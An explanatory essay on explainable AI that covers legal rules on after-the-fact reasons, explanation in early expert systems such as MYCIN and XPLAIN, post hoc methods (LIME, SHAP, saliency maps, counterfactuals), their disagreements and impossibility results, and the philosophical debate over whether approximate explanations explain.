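A justification also can't do everything people want from an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, lists several reasons for wanting an explanation, including to check a decision for fairness and to keep some control over one's own life. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what to change before applying again, so she needs to know the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. The bank could give her a sound justification for refusing people who score below 10, and she still wouldn't know that a raise of 10,000 would get her the loan. Taylor doubts that anyone can extract such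 information from many opaque systems and, like Babic and colleagues, recommends judging them largely by their outcomes. That may protect applicants as a group, but it wouldn't tell her what to change.

### Two legal rules about late reasons

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a strict rule for reasons supplied after a government agency's decision and contrasted it with a lenient rule for reasons supplied after a lower court's decision.

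The case concerned Federal Water Service Corporation, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for a plan to reorganise. While the Commission was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the plan, preferred shares would turn into shares in the new company. The Commission conceded that the managers had bought openly, honestly and at a fair price. But it ruled that they, unlike the other preferred shareholders, must give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The reason it gave was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

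The Court found that the earlier cases had established no such rule. The Commission then defended its order on a different ground, arguing that managers have great power over the timing and course of a reorganisation, and that its own long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. This was a much better argument, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order. The Court held that an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

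In the same opinion, the Court confirmed that an appeals court must uphold a lower court's decision if the result is correct, even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". This goes further than the practice Babic and colleagues describe, because the appeals court may replace the trial judge's stated reasons with better ones as well as ignore her motives.

The two rules differ in who has the authority to make the missing judgment. If a trial judge reaches the right result by a bad legal argument, the appeals court can supply a good one, and sending the case back for the judge to repeat her decision would waste time. But if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, and no jury has decided it, the appeals court can't decide it either. The Court put agencies in the same position as the jury. Congress had given the Commission, not the courts, the job of deciding what policy on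 managers' share purchases would be fair, and the Commission had only misread some cases without making that decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court added that an agency need not justify itself in any particular manner or with "artistic refinement", as long as it acted on grounds that can support its order. The Commission reconsidered and again ruled against the managers. A lower court overturned the new ruling, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1947. It held that the Commission's conclusion was the product of its administrative experience and that judges should not disturb it. The better argument justified the restriction only after the Commission, which had the authority to make the judgment, had made it.

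Neither rule depends on anyone's hidden motives. Even the strict one concerns only the grounds in the official record, which might themselves be a rationalisation. To that extent the law supports Babic and colleagues, but it doesn't support the idea that any good reason can justify a decision, no matter who thinks of it or when. Tom's place in the kidney queue seems closer to the Commission's order than to a trial judge's ruling. Suppose that a country has given a transplant agency the job of weighing need against expected survival, and the agency's algorithm weighed neither. A philosopher who later constructs a sound argument for Tom's place has shown that the agency could have justified it, but nobody has yet made the judgment that Tom was entitled to.

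Authority matters much less for beliefs, because anyone who can assess the evidence may do so. The physician may accept the system's diagnosis for a reason of her own, much as the appeals court may supply a better argument. Her ability limits which reasons she can supply. She can replace the system's reason with one about the edge because she knows what irregular edges mean, but she can't base a reason of her own on a pattern that only the system can detect.

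### Explanation in early expert systems

Programmers faced these questions long before neural networks became common. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, and many of them tried to make the programs explain their advice.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN project, the program's ability to explain its diagnoses of blood infections began with a command that its main programmer, Edward Shortliffe, had added to help him find faults. The command displayed the rule the program was currently using, written in the programming language Lisp. The group realised that physicians might find the display useful if it were in English, and over the next few years turned it into a set of commands for asking questions. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations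 came out as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the finished version worked. During a consultation, MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each point on the tree stood for something the program had to determine, such as the identity of an organism, and listed the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed. The rules were built from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English.

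In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY, and the program printed its current goal, to determine the organism's category, followed by the rule it was applying. It had already established the organism's shape, its reaction to a standard stain and its need for oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, these facts would be strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. The physician could type WHY again to see why the program needed the category, or HOW to see where one of the facts had come from. For the stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

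This is very close to the clerk reading from an exact log, but even MYCIN's explanations came only partly from the record. Separate code produced them, and the programmers had written into it their own knowledge of how MYCIN chose and applied rules. If someone had changed how MYCIN applied its rules and forgotten to update this code, the explanations could have become false without anybody noticing.

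The more serious complaint was that an accurate trace left out what users most wanted to know. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program multiplied the dose by 0.75, and it could report that it had done so. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and young doctors asked questions aloud as they used the program. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout, who was in the room, answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program couldn't have given that answer, because its programmers knew why each step made medical sense but didn't need to put the reasons into the code. The program could follow the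 steps without them, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

The trace gave the program's motivating reasons but omitted the normative ones. MYCIN had the same gap. Its rules summarised deeper knowledge about diseases, and *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argued that only an appeal to that knowledge could support them. A physician who doubted a rule could have MYCIN print it, but that would not show her whether the rule was good.

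Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the advice program and recorded how it did so. The second program combined medical facts with general principles. One fact was that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way, and one principle was to give less of a drug to a patient whose condition worsens its side effects. When a user asked why the finished program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN could state the facts and the principle behind the question. These reasons supported the advice and had also helped to produce it, so they were both normative and motivating. No one can do quite the same for a neural network, because Swartout was recovering reasons that a programmer had once had, and nobody ever had a medical reason for setting one of a network's weights to a particular value.

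Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, gave up the close link between the explanation and the trace. They thought that existing explanations were little more than lists of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. A good explanation, they argued, often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explaining as a distinct problem for a separate process to solve.

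*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, explained an expert system's decisions after they were made. The expert system supplied clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which ones reached the explainer. The explainer then searched its own knowledge base for concepts that would justify those clues, and another component put the result into English. REX was modeled on human experts, who don't recite every step when they explain a solution and may add arguments they didn't use to reach it.

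*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that a system followed from the "line of explanation" that the explainer constructs. Wick writes that experts forget many details of how they solved a problem and rebuild an account from memory and textbooks, and that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are so good. He also suggests that if a system's method is too complicated for the user, the explainer could present a simpler method that reaches the same solution. Such an explanation might give a physician a good argument for a diagnosis, but it would not describe how the system reached that diagnosis.

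*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a program that explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe while completely ignoring the trace of how they were made. RIETO took a finished plan, which could equally have come from a person, and searched a knowledge base for rules that supported whichever detail the user asked about. Kühn and Birk agreed that this would deceive developers, who need to check what the system really did. But a machinist wants to know whether the plan is good, and for that, they argued, an explainer independent of the system is better than a faithful trace because it can criticise the plan. If the user proposed a different cutting speed and all the relevant rules favoured it, RIETO would report that the suggestion was better.

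RIETO could produce a case against the conclusion it had to explain, which is a good answer to the charge of rationalisation. But it was not entirely impartial. When a user simply asked why the plan had a certain value, the program first looked for rules that agreed with the plan, and mentioned the rules against it only if it found none. To see both sides, the user had to ask about a specific alternative or request everything the program had on the subject. The explainer also used the same knowledge base as the planning system, although Kühn and Birk called it an independent check. A false rule about cast iron could therefore have produced both a bad plan and a convincing defence of it.

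RIETO could criticise a plan only because its knowledge of lathes came from textbooks, old cases and a human expert, not from the plan itself. A simple model fitted to a neural network's outputs has no such outside knowledge. If the network misclassifies a scar as cancer, a model that imitates it well will make the same error and give the physician reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

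## How post hoc explanations of AI models are computed

A simple model that copies a neural network's outputs, including its mistakes, may still show a physician what the network responded to. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known way to build such a model. Other methods calculate how much each input feature contributed to the output, colour the important pixels in an image, or search for a change to the input that would have altered the output. All of these methods leave something out, and they often give different explanations of the same output.

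### LIME

To explain an output for an X-ray, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, because an explanation in terms of individual pixels would be hard to interpret. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the network on every copy. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. In this model, each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The patches with the largest amounts are the explanation.

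In symbols, let f be the network, x the original image and g a candidate simple model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For each altered copy z, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of f and g and multiplies it by the copy's weight π(z), then adds up the results. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. The term Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of patches or words in an explanation.

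LIME can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples came from the atheism group.

The limits of a local explanation are easier to see in a black box with one input, such as f(x) = x². Suppose someone wants to explain its output at x = 1. The line that fits best very close to that point is 2x − 1. (LIME's line would be slightly higher, because LIME averages over a neighbourhood, but it would have the same slope if the samples were spread evenly around 1.) At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.2, and the true output is 1.21. At x = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. For negative x the line rises while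 the curve falls, so anyone who took the explanation to mean "a higher x gives a higher output" would be right near 1 but wrong there.

A user also has to decide how large the neighbourhood should be. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted lines to a wavy curve around the same point and found that the line rose over some ranges and fell over others. They compare the problem to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a long one the driver may do better to ignore the compass and look for an inter-city road.

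Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method, LIME, was fairly robust to randomness in its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The list of image patches that LIME produces does not show this uncertainty.

LIME also can't describe anything that the patches don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no particular patch is responsible because the tone covers the whole image. The same problem would arise with a network that responded to the overall brightness of one hospital's scanner. Ribeiro and colleagues add that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and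 showing the user the result, so that the physician would at least know when the fit is poor.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Babic and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she calls the taxi, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob calls, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. The total is $20 either way, but each person's contribution depends on who calls the taxi. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over the two orders, so Alice owes (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob owes (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

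Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to the features of a model's input and called the result SHAP. The amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, which they call the base value. If there are n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

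The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The quantity v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is how much the expected output changes when i is also known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature an amount and add the amounts up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the amounts and the base value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets an amount of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its amount doesn't fall. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights in place of its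 usual ones.

These properties guarantee a consistent division of the total, but they don't guarantee that the division shows how the features work together. Suppose that one model outputs 1 only when an X-ray shows both an irregular edge and a dense shadow, and that another adds 0.5 for each:

| Features present | Model that needs both | Model that adds 0.5 for each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
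| Edge only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Density only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Consider two models that use an irregular edge and density as evidence of cancer. One outputs 1 only when both features are present, and the other adds 0.5 for each. When a case with both features is compared with a baseline of neither, the edge adds 0 in the first model if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. In the additive model it adds 0.5 in either order. The same is true of density, so the two models get identical explanations. But if a physician decides that the irregular edge is only a blur in the image and removes it, the output falls to 0 in the first model and to 0.5 in the additive model. She can't tell from the Shapley values which of these will happen.

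A separate number for the pair would distinguish the models, because it would be 1 in the model that needs both features and 0 in the additive one. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed Shapley values extended in this way. They describe a model faithfully if they include combinations as large as any that the model uses. But 20 features have more than a million combinations, and a deep network may use very large ones. Standard SHAP compresses all of this into one number per feature. Von Luxburg argued that researchers can guarantee good explanations mainly for models so simple that they don't need explaining.

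SHAP also requires an estimate of what the model would output without a given feature, but most models can't run with a missing input. The software therefore fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the model's outputs. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old loan applicant who has been in her job for 30 years. A SHAP value may then partly reflect the model's outputs for these impossible cases.

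### Saliency maps

The coloured patch on the physician's screen is a saliency map, which shows which pixels mattered to the model's cancer score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. A program can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

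A gradient can miss an important feature. If the score rises with the density of a shadow and then levels off, the gradient for a very dense shadow is near zero, even though removing the shadow would sharply lower the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline, often an all-black image, and gradually changing it into the real one. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed. Two other variants are meant to produce cleaner maps: SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map.

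All these maps show where the network responded, but not which feature mattered there. A patch over the shadow could mean that its edge, density or size mattered. Some maps also show only the strength of an effect, not its direction, so a region that lowered the cancer score looks the same as one that raised it.

A map can also look right without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise everyday objects and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from output to input. At each step they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. After the last step, none of the learned weights remained, so a map that reflected the network's learning should have changed completely. They ran similar tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten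 digits and pictures of clothes.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same throughout. The positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients maps soon lost any relation to the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

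In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised the false labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

In a medical case in the paper's appendix, Adebayo and colleagues took a network that had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and compared its guided backpropagation map with one from the same type of network with entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. The maps that failed their tests also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces sharp boundaries in a picture without a trained model. They could explain this for a simple one-layer network, where a boundary in the image switches on a different pattern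 of units from the smooth areas around it, whatever the weights are, so the boundary stands out in the map. A map of this kind might trace the irregular edge of the physician's shadow even if the network had never learned that irregular edges matter.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results of the original tests depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for an untrained one, so it passed this test. Failing the original tests doesn't show that a method never tracks the model. The bone X-rays still show that nobody can tell from a single map whether it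 tracks the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

"If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed such statements as a way to explain decisions to the people affected without describing the system's internal workings. To find one, a program leaves the model f as it is and searches for an altered input x′ that produces the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real input x. It minimises

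λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

Unlike LIME's linear approximation, a counterfactual gives the model's exact output for the input it mentions, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on that input. For example, if f(x) = x² and someone at x = 1 wants an output of 9, the nearest input that works is x = 3. LIME's line, 2x − 1, reaches 9 at x = 5, where the model's actual output is 25.

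Several changes would have got the bank's applicant her loan, and which of them is smallest depends on how one measures distance, such as how many years in a job count as much as 10,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues met this problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. A simple measure of distance gave the result that one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for the network to predict an average first-year result. Wachter and colleagues got sensible answers when they divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and added up the results. This measure also favours changes to only a few features.

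A counterfactual includes only some of the factors behind a decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the search for counterfactuals changed both race and exam score for the two Black students, which revealed that the network used race. For the three white students, scored by the same network, it changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

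The method also treats the features as if they could vary separately. If the bank's applicant gets an extra 10,000 of income by moving to a new employer, her years in the job go back to zero, and her score falls from 8 to 7 (10 − 3 + 0).

For images, the nearest counterfactual is often useless because changes barely visible to people can make a classifier produce a completely different label. The physician might see two X-rays that look identical, one labelled cancer and the other not. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe which altered images are realistic.

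### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another explanation of the same decision.

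Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words, usually fewer than a tenth of the words appeared in the same position on both lists.

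With photographs, agreement between the methods depended on the size of the features they ranked. LIME and SHAP both ranked patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the output with the output at a baseline. With a baseline of x = 0 they give 1 − 0 = 1, with x = −1 they give 1 − 1 = 0, and with x = 3 they give 1 − 9 = −8. The baseline therefore determines whether the feature is credited with raising the output, lowering it or neither. This fits the data on defendants, where the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and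 disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to what the inventors of each method took an explanation to be. The gradient method assumes that the true explanation is already in the network's calculations. Integrated Gradients assumes that an input can only be explained relative to a reference point. The paper that introduced a third technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, supported it mostly with pictures that looked convincing, the kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues found misleading.

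Users can't choose sensibly between explanations from different methods unless they know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Because so many explanations are defensible, people can also choose or design one that hides what a model relies on.

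*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that different explanation methods agree more closely about it. This may help with new systems, but not with those already in use. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since methods with the same limitation can agree on a wrong answer. For example, any method that gives each feature a single number will have trouble distinguishing a model that needs both features from one that adds their effects.

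### The impossibility theorem

In the x² example, comparison with a baseline gave 0 or −8 for a feature that was pushing the output up. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the amounts assigned to the features and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed within a certain range, for example whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

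The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its amounts add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, the amount for a feature depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

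1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Suppose she uses a rule to turn the amounts into a yes or no answer. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it gives "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the chance that it gives "no" when the true answer is no. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. She can therefore get a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1 without looking at the model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the amounts can guarantee a higher sum across all the models in the family.

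The proof relies on the baseline. One can leave any model unchanged near the case in question but change it elsewhere, which alters its average output for the baseline and hence the amount that the feature receives. A large enough change can produce any amount. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have exactly the same explanation as one whose output falls.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, but that doesn't show how often the methods mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the explanations would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test.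 On the tables, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, but the features were individual pixels, so this is weak evidence about explanations that use larger patches.

The theorem has exceptions. Most of these methods correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient correctly shows what a small enough change would do. SHAP values also correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results. That doesn't follow, just as x can be assigned an amount of 0 for x² at x = 1 even though changing x there changes the result.

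Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and observing the output, which can take a lot of computation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs per model would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a watermark ten pixels in size, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change.

### Whether newer methods do better

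Some newer methods pass the test that guided backpropagation failed. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes a method that breaks an image into wavelets, which are patterns at different scales, instead of pixels. The method's maps changed substantially as the researchers randomised the network's layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for an image classifier designed to show how much each patch contributes. These maps improve on ones that ignore the network's weights, but the test is undemanding. The plain gradient had already passed it in 2018, yet did no better than guessing in the image tests of Bilodeau and colleagues.

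Another approach assigns attribution scores to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions in which just one group of features is correlated, while scores for groups can succeed. Its method builds the groups into the network during training, so, like the 2025 classifier, it doesn't explain an existing black box.

There may also be a computational limit on any general method. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs from 2024 and 2025 that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful to the model is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient solution. Oh still defends post hoc methods for scientific work, as approximations that researchers design for a particular task and check against evidence.

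In the physician's case, someone could run such a check by smoothing the edge of the shadow in a copy of the X-ray and seeing whether the system still recommends a biopsy. The hard part is leaving the rest of the image unchanged, which the image generator of Cooke and colleagues often failed to do.

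## Whether an approximate explanation still explains

Because LIME's linear model differs from the network it imitates, some critics conclude that LIME and similar methods only rationalise the outputs of black boxes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A post hoc method describes a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.
2. The second model differs from the black box in how it calculates its outputs and, for some inputs, in the outputs themselves.
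3. An explanation of an output must describe what produced it.
4. So a post hoc method doesn't explain the black box's output.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made this charge in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), which shares two authors with *Justifiability and AI*. They call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they give "ersatz", because users are likely to think they understand the black box better when they don't. They make an exception for researchers who use many different approximations to come up with hypotheses and then test them. They mainly oppose regulators requiring such explanations before a company can sell a medical device.

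The first premise is true of LIME, which builds a second model to approximate the black box, but not of every post hoc method. A counterfactual explanation gives the black box's own output for an altered input, and a gradient is computed from the network's own weights. An engineer who covers the metal marker on an X-ray and sees the cancer score fall is also testing the original model.

A user may still learn very little from these methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two saliency maps for one photograph, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other. This problem arises because the explanations are partial, so it is separate from the rationalisation objection, which is about false explanations.

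### Whether a perfect explanation would be the model itself

Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the model any more. So if people still need the model, any explanation of it must be inaccurate somewhere.

Rudin's argument succeeds against an explanation that is supposed to stand in for the whole model, but not against one that claims less. It shows that a readable explanation of a black box has to leave something out, but not that the explanation has to be false. For example, "Without the missed payment, your score would have been 11" is exactly true of the bank's applicant, although the bank couldn't use it to score other customers.

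Rudin also argues that if a surrogate model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. But software can catch disagreements fairly easily by running both models on the patient's X-ray and withholding the explanation if the outputs differ. Cases where the two models reach the same output for different reasons are much harder to notice.

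Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. In that model, race still predicted the scores after controlling for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear. If its scores fall steeply with age among young defendants and then level off, a straight line will misestimate the scores at many ages. If the racial groups also differ in age, race will appear to account for some of that error. Rudin concludes that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

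Rudin suggests calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Better still, developers could use models that people can read. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Such a model may not help the physician. Rudin believes developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but Babic and colleagues expect that strictly requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning and whatever accuracy it brings.

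### The reply from idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that post hoc methods use a different and imperfectly faithful model. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because scientists deliberately use false models to understand the world. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, treats molecules as taking up almost no space and not attracting one another. No real molecules are like that, yet someone who learns the law can understand why the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day.

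Other models are further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. Biologists explain this with a model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes complications that would otherwise hide the pattern.

Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies have the same benefits. LIME's linear model is simple enough to follow. It sets the influence of minor features to zero, which makes the major ones stand out. It also ignores large changes to the input, which a loan applicant is less likely to be able to make than small ones.

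The comparison with the ideal gas law is weakest where LIME sets an influence to zero. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, but anyone competent to use it knows that real molecules attract one another, and so recognises this as a simplification. A physician who sees an X-ray with everything except the shadow greyed out doesn't know whether the rest of the image affected the network's output, so she may conclude that it didn't.

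*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) gives two examples that help show how much falsehood an explanation can contain. In the first, from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring, so he doesn't understand why it burned down. In the second, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands the collapse.

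Páez takes the bridge as evidence that explanations needn't be true. Both examples fit a more limited conclusion, that an explanation can rely on an approximately true theory as long as it gets the cause right. The engineer can be right about what brought the bridge down, and his theory gets the forces very nearly right, while the owner of the house has the wrong cause. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues against requiring explanations to be true, but still holds that a representation such as the gas law should be approximately true, even though the assumptions behind it need not be. Fleisher himself writes that if a bank blames an applicant's low income for a refusal, her income must actually have driven the decision.

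The third premise is therefore too strong. A weaker, more plausible version requires an explanation to be right about which factors made the difference, but allows it to simplify how the system combined them. LIME could then explain the biopsy recommendation by correctly identifying the shadow, even though the network isn't linear. "High risk because of race" wouldn't explain a COMPAS score if COMPAS doesn't use race. The objection then counts against particular explanations, and someone has to check each one. Fleisher admits that many might fail, since different methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare for now.

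### Functional understanding

Páez thinks researchers should aim for understanding rather than explanation in the traditional sense. He compares a good model of a black box to a subway map. The map gets the distances between stations wrong, but passengers can rely on it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. How accurate a map has to be depends on who is using it, so an engineer planning a new tunnel would need a different one.

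In their defence of post hoc explanations in medicine, Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez and argue that an approximation can give doctors functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how a system's output will change when its input changes. They cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations improved people's predictions, and another in which radiologists did better with saliency maps. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output. For example, a doctor who knows that smoother edges lower the cancer score can be more cautious about a low score on a blurred image.

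Páez offers doubtful support here, because he argues in the same paper that functional understanding isn't enough. He thinks that changing a few inputs and watching the outputs gives someone only a weak basis for predicting what will happen next, and that real what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works. That requirement seems too strict for the physician. If she correctly predicts the system's outputs on the kinds of images she sees, it hardly matters that she couldn't derive her predictions from the network's structure. But Páez also points out that patterns in past data may not hold in future data, and functional understanding gives her little warning of when they will stop holding.

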